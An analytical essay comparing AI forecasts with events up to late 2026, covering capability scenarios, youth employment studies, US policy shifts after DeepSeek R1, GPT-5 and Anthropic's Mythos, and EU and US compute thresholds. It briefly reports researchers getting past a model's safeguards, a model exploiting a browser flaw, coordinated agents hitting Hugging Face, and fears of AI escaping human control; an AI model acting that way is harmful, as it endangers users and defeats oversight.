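| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer | Past slow; moderate for some well-specified work |
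| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories rapidly improve solar cells | Years of research take months or days | Rapid in parts of mathematics |
| Office and creative work | Filling an online grocery basket | No separate item | Better than customer service agents, paralegals and clerks; writes a prize-worthy book and negotiates the contract | Past slow, short of rapid |
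| Household robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory | Slow at most |
| Driving | No separate item | Robotaxis go anywhere people can drive | No separate item | Moderate not reached |

For software, the slow scenario roughly means that AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person one working day. Claude Opus 4.6 has passed that level on METR's tasks, although these are tidier than most freelance jobs. The moderate scenario requires near-certain success on a week's work, which is longer than METR can reliably measure. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the instructions ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could check how much the agents had copied. They still accepted that agents can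 now work for very long periods without getting stuck.

AI has solved famous open problems, which fits the description of rapid progress in research, but only in mathematics. In AI research, METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, so a year's progress takes about six months. This is remarkable but much slower than making years of progress in days.

Robots are much further behind. Companies have filmed humanoid robots handling dishes, but these videos do not show that the robots are as cheap and reliable as people. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in some cities but are still far from being able to drive anywhere.

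No single scenario therefore fits late 2026. Most participants who departed from the scenario descriptions expected this, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expect industrial and skilled trade jobs to fall from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while business and professional jobs hold steady at about 20%. But if software keeps advancing faster than robotics, office workers may be affected first.

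### Young workers and total employment

The most worrying evidence so far comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI. Older workers saw little effect, and wages in the exposed jobs rose. Firms that were simply replacing people with AI would have little reason to pay more, so Karger and colleagues read the results as a sign that firms want fewer but more experienced staff.

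The Danish study, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, gives a reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. If it had, the decline should have been larger at firms that had adopted AI, but they found no strong link between the two. Something else, such as weaker demand for certain services, may have reduced hiring in the same occupations.

The Danish result does not fully rule out that AI has reduced the hiring of juniors. A firm might stop hiring them because it expects to need fewer soon, or its employees might use chatbots that the firm never officially adopted. In either case, comparing adopters with other firms would miss part of the effect. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's.

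Studies of the whole workforce have found little change. Gimbel and colleagues, for example, found that the mix of occupations in America was broadly stable. This does not contradict the study of young workers, because a large effect on a small group can be too small to notice in a national total. Suppose young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. If AI caused all of a 13% fall in their employment, and none of them found other work, total employment would fall by only 0.26%.

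The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on total employment but is inconclusive on entry-level jobs. They deserve only modest credit for the total employment forecast, since a forecast of no change would have done as well. Their account of slow adoption is more informative, and it fits the fact that Americans use generative AI for a small share of their working hours.

### Too slow on capability and right on jobs

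A forecaster can badly underestimate AI and still be right about employment, because the effect on jobs depends on three things multiplied together:

jobs lost = share of work AI can do × share of that work firms give to AI × share of the saved labour that firms turn into job cuts

Suppose a forecaster in 2024 expected that by 2026 AI would be able to do 20% of all work, firms would give it 20% of that work, and half the labour saved would become job cuts. The forecast is then that 2% of jobs will be cut (20% × 20% × 50%). If AI can in fact do 50% of all work but firms give it only 8% of that, and half the labour saved still becomes job cuts, the result is also 2%. The forecast of job cuts is right only because the estimate of capability was far too low and the estimate of adoption was too high, and the two errors cancelled.

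An accurate forecast of slow adoption may not stay accurate. If firms later gave AI 40% of the work it could do, the loss in this example would rise to 10% of jobs even if AI did not improve further. When use has long lagged behind capability, it can rise suddenly if a common obstacle disappears. This happened on a small scale when GPT-5 began choosing the model for its users.

The last number in the formula could also fall if demand grows as it did in radiology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people across the economy to move to work that AI does not yet do, and to specifying and supervising the work it does. Economists don't simply expect the jobs most exposed to AI to shrink either. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between economists' forecasts for 43 groups of occupations and a standard measure of exposure to language models.

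## How the United States government changed its view of AI progress, 2025–2026

Senior American officials, unlike the economists who answered these surveys, rarely put numbers on what they expect, so one has to infer their expectations from speeches, executive orders and posts on X. In 2025 the Trump administration mostly dismissed warnings about powerful AI as exaggerated. By the summer of 2026 it was deciding when companies could release their best models. Officials reacted most strongly to three releases: R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026.

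### DeepSeek and the race with China

President Trump had chosen a direction before any of these models made news. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, he revoked an order by President Biden under which developers had to test powerful models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Three days later he issued his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. (The author discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee.)

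On the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model that was far cheaper than its American rivals. A week later, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value in a single day. Writing in Fortune, Meyer (2025) thought the news had caught the administration off guard as much as it had investors. Trump called R1 "a wake-up call" for American industry. According to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek 'wake-up call' for US tech giants*, he also saw it as a positive development because companies might no longer need to spend billions to get the same results.

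R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could follow the leaders closely and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that China was about to overtake them. The training cost that people quoted, about $6 million, covered only a final training run and left out the research behind it. DeepSeek's next model, R2, was late by August. The company had reportedly tried to train it on Huawei's chips, at the Chinese authorities' urging, and then had to go back to Nvidia's. In April 2026 Chinese language models were still about seven months behind American ones, by an Epoch AI estimate cited in GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*

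The administration took R1 as a reason to develop AI faster. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested new models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

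### GPT-5 and "the Doomer narratives"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and annoyed many of its users. The software that chose which version of the model should answer didn't work properly, usage limits were tight, and people disliked the new personality. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things". Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that the name also did lasting damage. OpenAI had taught people to expect a much larger model with each whole number, and GPT-5 was a refinement that might earlier have been called something like GPT-4.5. GPT-5's time horizon was on METR's existing trend, but many commentators concluded that AI was close to its limits.

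Two days after the launch, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." By doomers he meant people who fear that AI will escape human control. They had predicted, he wrote, that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he saw models from different companies getting similar scores and the companies repeatedly overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible during a rapid take-off.

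Sacks praised "strong improvement" in quality and price, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quoted his warning that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His post was mainly about how evenly the best capabilities were spread across companies, but he also called AGI overhyped. Transformer worried that GPT-5's botched launch would leave people like Sacks with "a false sense of security". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted Sacks' post in full as *David Sacks is correct*. The blogger liked GPT-5 a good deal but still thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, including utopian ones.

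Sacks drew his conclusion too early. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of the kind he was attacking, describes only unreliable agents in mid-2025 and has AI take over AI research from March 2027, nineteen months after his post. Similar scores in August 2025 were therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not a take-off was coming.

Suppose someone had given a 2027 take-off a 20% chance, and thought they would see closely matched models in 2025 with a probability of 90% if it was coming and 95% if it was not. After seeing them, the chance should fall to

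(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 19%

These numbers are invented, but any pair of similar likelihoods gives much the same result. Sacks's observation was a good argument only against people who had expected one company to pull well ahead of the others by the summer of 2025.

### Sacks's claims sixteen months later

| Claim | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leading models perform about equally well | Largely true of public models | Roughly true, with leads of some months |
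| Companies keep overtaking each other | True | True |
| There is no rapid take-off | True, but the forecasts were for later | Still true, though AI now speeds up AI research |
| Models are becoming specialised | Partly true | Doubtful |
| Five major American companies compete at the frontier | Plausible | Three have a clear lead |
| Open models offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost | Too vague to test | Too vague to test |
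| People must prompt AI heavily and check its work | True | True of most work, less so in software and mathematics |
| Predictions of apocalyptic job losses are overhyped | No such losses | No such losses; the effect on young workers is disputed |

The hardest test of the first claim was Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as far better at hacking than earlier models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, said that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within a few months. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* (Bailey, 2026) reports that by early May, about a month later, OpenAI had given selected users GPT-5.5-Cyber, which finds and patches similar software flaws. Companies clearly kept overtaking each other after that. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in the autumn, and Anthropic solved the Riemann hypothesis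 two months later.

However, there is one sign that Anthropic may be pulling away from other developers. The recent acceleration that METR measured was larger for Anthropic's models than for all developers' models together, though flaws in the measurements could also explain the gap. Public models are an imperfect guide in any case, because a take-off would begin inside a company. A three-month lead also matters more as progress gets faster. If the pace doubles, three months brings as much progress as six months did before.

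Sacks is still right that no company has taken off and left the others far behind, but his view of the mechanism no longer holds. The doomers he described expected AI to improve AI, and METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this, although people still run the research.

His claim about specialisation has held up less well, partly by his own account. Sacks explained in April 2026 that better coding models are also better at finding bugs, and therefore at finding weaknesses and combining them into an attack. A model can therefore become dangerous in one field because it improved in another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each model specialises in its own field. The number of leading companies has also shrunk. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google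 DeepMind as having a clear lead.

Nobody can say what it means for an open model, which anyone can download and run, to have 80% of a capability. It is easier to measure how long open models take to catch up. Clark expected Chinese open models to match Mythos a year to eighteen months after the American rivals did, which would be 2027 at the earliest. A company choosing a cheap chatbot may care mostly about Sacks's percentages, but officials worried about hackers need to know how long the delay will be.

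Sacks has been right about jobs so far, for the reasons that economists and the Princeton paper *AI as Normal Technology* gave. There is no agreed test for his statement that AI models are "at zero" in setting their own goals. Models need less supervision than in 2025, since they can now work for hours on a well-specified software task, but a mathematician still guided the Riemann proof.

### Mythos

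About a week before Mythos came out, Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms about the safety of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks. CNBC first reported this, and Reuters repeated it in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

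Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not release it to the public, saying that it could beat human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. That week Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting to warn them, according to two sources cited in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. (The Hill dates the meeting to the day of the announcement, GZERO Media to three days later.) Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* noted that none of Anthropic's published examples involved a financial institution. In one of them, however, the model had compromised a web browser so that a hacker's site could read data from another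 site, which could easily make a Treasury Secretary think of online banking.

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, gave the clearest statement that officials had changed their minds about the pace of AI. He told The Hill that "a bunch of people" in the administration were coming to realise, in the newspaper's paraphrase, that AI development had not plateaued, contrary to what some officials had predicted the previous summer (*Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert*, 2026). He also said the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". Ball had left the White House eight months earlier, so he was describing former colleagues. Neither he nor The Hill named the officials who had predicted a plateau, and Sacks's post does not contain such a prediction.

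Some people suspected that Anthropic's warnings were a sales pitch, and *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one specialist's view that they were pure hype. The best evidence against this view comes from outside the company. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it a "step up" from models that were already improving rapidly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that it fixed more security bugs in April, using Mythos, than in the previous fifteen months combined. Even Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, said on his podcast that while one always had to ask whether the company's alarms were part of a "Chicken Little routine", this one was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

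Mythos was a sound but late reason to stop believing in a plateau. METR's public time horizon measurements had already shown rapid growth since GPT-5.

Some reactions went too far in the other direction. Chris McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media that Anthropic would have a model twice as powerful as Mythos in four months, four times as powerful in eight months and eight times as powerful in a year. METR's time horizons have recently doubled at about that rate, but they measure the length of tasks that models can complete, which is not the same as power. Nobody could check McGuire's forecast because he didn't say how to measure power.

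### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Meanwhile, the administration was in court with Anthropic, a company it needed to hear from. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. In February 2026 Trump wrote that the government would "not do business with them again". In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. A federal judge blocked Trump's directive to all agencies that month, but the dispute over the designation continued.

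Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the designation a "self-inflicted blind spot". He argues that a company can hardly give the government a frank picture of what is coming while the government officially treats it as a national security threat.

The argument is plausible, but the record supports only part of it. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos's offensive and defensive capabilities before releasing the model, and Amodei was on the call with Vance and Bessent. The company also had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre. But officials lacked early experience with the model. According to GZERO Media, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency still had no access about two weeks after the announcement. By May, one group of officials was phasing Anthropic's products out of government while another was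 trying to get Mythos into more agencies. The designation clearly made it harder for agencies to use the model, but it is unclear whether officials would have heard about it sooner without the quarrel.

Relations with Anthropic improved once the administration wanted access. On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei, and both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Hegseth remained hostile, telling Congress about two weeks later that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

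### An executive order, withdrawn and then signed

In early May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering government reviews of new models before release, nearly the same idea that Trump had scrapped on his first day. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's centre early access to their models. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the head of the National Economic Council, said that models should go through a process to prove they are safe, "just like an FDA drug". That evening Wiles backed away from the comparison and promised to empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

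Trump invited technology executives to a 21 May signing ceremony for an executive order on AI, then refused to sign it, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post for a seat on a science advisory council, had phoned Trump to object, according to the Politico account in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). The reversal angered Wiles and Bessent, who had worried that AI-assisted attacks could destabilise the banks. They persuaded Trump to sign a weaker version.

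The president signed the executive order on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers show the government their most capable models before a wider release. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes from the May draft. First, the government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer's other trusted partners did. The draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had asked for 14. Second, the final order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted. By its express terms, the order does not create a licensing requirement.

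### Ninety minutes' notice

Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that it had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials with a report on how its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Anthropic says that at about 1 p.m. the next day the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down.

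Anthropic did not comply, and a few hours later it received a letter imposing export controls. Such controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad, but these barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in America or worked for Anthropic. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about what the Amazon report showed. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5,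 could find them too. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

Both statements could be true, since a model may be the best in the world at hacking and still have done nothing remarkable in one test. Each side also had reasons to say what it did. Anthropic had described Mythos as exceptional in April, and in June it needed to show that this finding was ordinary. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Fable (Nolan, 2026) reports motives broader than the test, including fears of unauthorised Chinese access and of cyberattacks in general.

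Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company began to restore access the next day. The new policy also applied to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats OpenAI's case as the answer to whether officials had singled Anthropic out. It is only a partial answer, because Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, while OpenAI received the request before its launch and approval within two weeks.

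The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president could use such a system to favour friendly companies or demand particular political content. In August 2025, Sacks had described something very similar, the merging of corporate and state power, as the most likely AI dystopia. In June 2026 he objected to the limits on releases, writing that the country would deviate from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the sudden controls had confirmed foreign governments' existing fear that America would turn the models off when it got angry.

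### What Trump said in the autumn

President Trump's statements diverged from his officials' actions. Wiles, Bessent and others met almost daily over the summer to discuss AI risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). They grew more worried in July, after hundreds of coordinated agents running on OpenAI's systems affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Trump still wanted speed above all, to stay ahead of China, and dismissed the idea of a coordinated slowdown.

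On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

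Trump's tone softened between September and November, but it is hard to infer a forecast from what he said. Someone can expect superintelligence next year and think it harmless, or not expect it and still want guardrails against hackers. Trump said throughout that America must beat China, which implies that he thinks AI is very important but not that he expects any particular capability by a particular date.

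### Changed minds, changed staff and elections

Some of the change in policy came from different people taking charge of it rather than from anyone changing their mind about AI. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had designed much of the light-touch policy, had left or were leaving by June, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes influence passing to Lutnick, Bessent and Wiles. Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI, listened to Bessent, whose job includes watching for risks to banks.

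Following one person over time avoids this problem, and the best-documented case is Sacks. In August 2025 he thought AGI was overhyped. In April 2026 he accepted that the new hacking ability was real. In May he helped stop an order meant to deal with it, and in June he opposed limits on releases. He changed his mind about a capability but not about what the government should do. A better forecast would probably not have changed his advice, at least on this question.

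Lutnick moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025 he said that safety standards would no longer limit innovators, and a year later he signed the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market. He may have come to believe that models were more dangerous, but Axios quotes no statement from him about what AI can do. The dispute also restored his standing in the White House, where he had reportedly been out of favour.

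Politics was pushing the same way. Only a minority of voters viewed AI positively by April 2026, and many blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) notes that much of Trump's own movement favours regulation. The right had been fighting over AI since well before Mythos. In January the former White House strategist Steve Bannon called the dispute "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" in an interview for *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026).

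Public opinion soured over many months, whereas the administration published a plan for very light regulation on 20 March and was holding emergency meetings within days of 7 April. A gradual shift in public opinion cannot explain so sudden a change, so Mythos very probably determined its timing. Mythos may have had less effect on what officials then proposed. One of two sources who described a plan for the Pentagon to test models before government agencies use them told Axios that the work had begun before Mythos (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*).

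The June export controls are the hardest to explain. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) reports the view that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests that spite was not the whole explanation, and improved relations in April suggest that Bessent and Wiles, at least, did not share Hegseth's hostility. But alarm at Fable's abilities does not easily explain the controls either, because the government had been told the release date and could have objected before 9 June. Nearly everything known about its reasons comes from anonymous officials and the company they were acting against. The framework might show which abilities officials now test for and how soon they expect them, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions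 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (2026).

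## Laws that used computing power to predict which models would matter

American officials seldom wrote down what they expected of AI, but legislators can hardly avoid doing so, because a law takes years to pass and has to suit the technology that exists when it applies. The European Union's AI Act contains two such forecasts. In April 2021 the European Commission forecast which sort of AI would cause harm. In 2023 negotiators added a forecast about how to recognise the most powerful models in advance, and American lawmakers made much the same one.

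### From uses to models

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) divided uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It would have banned governments from scoring citizens on their behaviour, for example, and imposed strict rules on software that sorts job applications. The maker of a chatbot would mostly have had to ensure people knew they were talking to a machine.

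These rules relied on developers knowing what their AI systems were for. That was reasonable for most commercial AI in 2021, when a hospital bought one program to read X-rays and an employer bought another to rank applicants. But a large language model can rank applicants, write poems or look for flaws in software, and its developer may not know which of these a customer has in mind. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model, ten months before the proposal, so the Commission could have foreseen the problem, although few people were using such models yet.

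ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while national governments and the European Parliament were still amending the proposed EU AI Act. The governments' version, adopted a week later, already included some rules for general-purpose systems. Parliament proposed duties for the developers of large models in June 2023, and the two sides agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models that December. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the result as a parallel regime. The original rules depend on what people use a system for, while the new ones depend on the model itself.

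The chapter on general-purpose models, a late addition, has applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), partly because the technical standards that companies need are late.

### Counting operations

Negotiators wanted the strictest duties to fall on the most capable models, and they wanted to identify those models before the public started using them. They settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. A common estimate for language models is

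training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and the company trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

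6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A second way to estimate the total starts with the number of chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, multiplies that number by the chips' top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they would need 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months.

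A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law treats a model as needing special duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a "simple decision rule". Four measures used one:

| Measure | Threshold | Main duties above it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Tell the government about training and share the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
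| EU AI Act, agreed in December 2023 | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |

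Llama 3.1 is therefore nearly four times over the European line but well under the American ones.

Each threshold implied a forecast that a model's capability would track its training compute, so that the dangerous models would be above the threshold, and a second forecast that few models would cross it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10²⁶ threshold as a proxy for capability and risk that governments would raise over time to keep the number of models above it small.

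### How many models crossed the line

When European negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ in December 2023, companies had announced about four models at or above it, judging by a list that Epoch AI keeps. By mid-2025 the list had 33, with another 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out. They came from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. The number had thus grown about eightfold before the duties even applied. (Epoch AI does not count each variant of a model separately, so a regulator that did would find more.)

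The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing so fast that models were bound to exceed any fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth at 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times as many.

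Grok-3 was also the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. It appeared a month after Trump revoked the order that set this threshold. Companies had to report training plans as well as finished models, so the order may have covered some runs in progress, but it probably never covered a model that the public could use.

California's threshold will soon cover many models too. In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

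Even the counts of existing models are rough, because many companies do not publish their training compute and Epoch AI often has to estimate it from a model's benchmark scores. Regulators depend on the figures companies give them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical way to check them.

### How closely capability followed compute

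Good evidence supported the forecast about capability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that models with more training compute were clearly better at predicting the next token of a text. Compute also predicts average benchmark scores, though less well, but it does not reliably predict how well a model does any one task. This is a problem for a law about dangerous models, because officials worry about particular abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. The 2023 executive order partly allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

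Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from benchmark scores also tests how closely the two are linked. Epoch AI took models whose compute was known, hid each model's figure in turn, and estimated it from that model's scores and the data on the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly accurate when models' compute differs by factors of hundreds. But Epoch AI had to leave out less efficient older models to get this result, and it did not try the method on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

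Training compute predicts a model's abilities less well over time, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in an estimate that Carollo and colleagues cite, then an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. A fixed compute threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models.

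DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, changed governments' view of the AI race more than any other model that winter, but it was below the European threshold. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters in use. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula then gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. About a fifth of R1's compute reportedly went on further training to improve its reasoning, which would bring the total to roughly 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

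The computing used in distillation, or training one model on another's output, is even harder to count. Suppose a developer has a model with 400 billion parameters write two trillion tokens, then trains a model with 70 billion parameters on them. Training the smaller model takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Writing the text takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues would leave out the writing because anyone can reuse the text to train other models, but they note that a recital of the Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count. Either way, the smaller model in this invented example stays below the threshold. The total is at most 2.4 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the threshold, because neither method counts the far larger amount of computing used to train the first model.

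Some improvements need very little computing power. One technique trains a finished model on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations for a model the size of Llama 3.1, less than a ten-thousandth of what the original training used. In one evaluation, it raised the average score modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2, but such techniques can improve a specific ability much more.

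The largest change since 2023 is that models now improve by computing for longer when they answer. An answer of 500 tokens from a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model instead reasons for 50,000 tokens in each of a hundred attempts, it uses 10,000 times as many. None of these operations count toward the thresholds, which cover only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would need 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that can reason at length. These figures are illustrative, but they would put two models with the same ability on opposite sides of every threshold in the table.

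Reasoning models also need extra training to learn to use their thinking time well, and that training counts toward the threshold. But in 2023 the drafters chose to measure training compute, the quantity that then drove most progress. Within a year of the deal, OpenAI released o1, and much of its improvement came from using more computing power while answering.

### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but reply that regulators need a measure they can use before a model exists, and that no other works as well. A company can estimate training compute while it is still planning, whereas benchmark scores come only after training. Outsiders can check the estimate, at least in principle, against records of chips and electricity. Compute also tracks cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. A university laboratory with a small model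 can tell immediately that the rules do not apply.

The AI Act's threshold also creates only a presumption that a model poses a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, and an expert panel can alert them to such models. Officials could use this power in a case like R1. Developers of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not so capable, but they have to prove it, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. If they fail, the classification applies from the moment the model met the conditions, so arguing does not gain them time. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is outside its definition of a frontier model, however capable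 it is.

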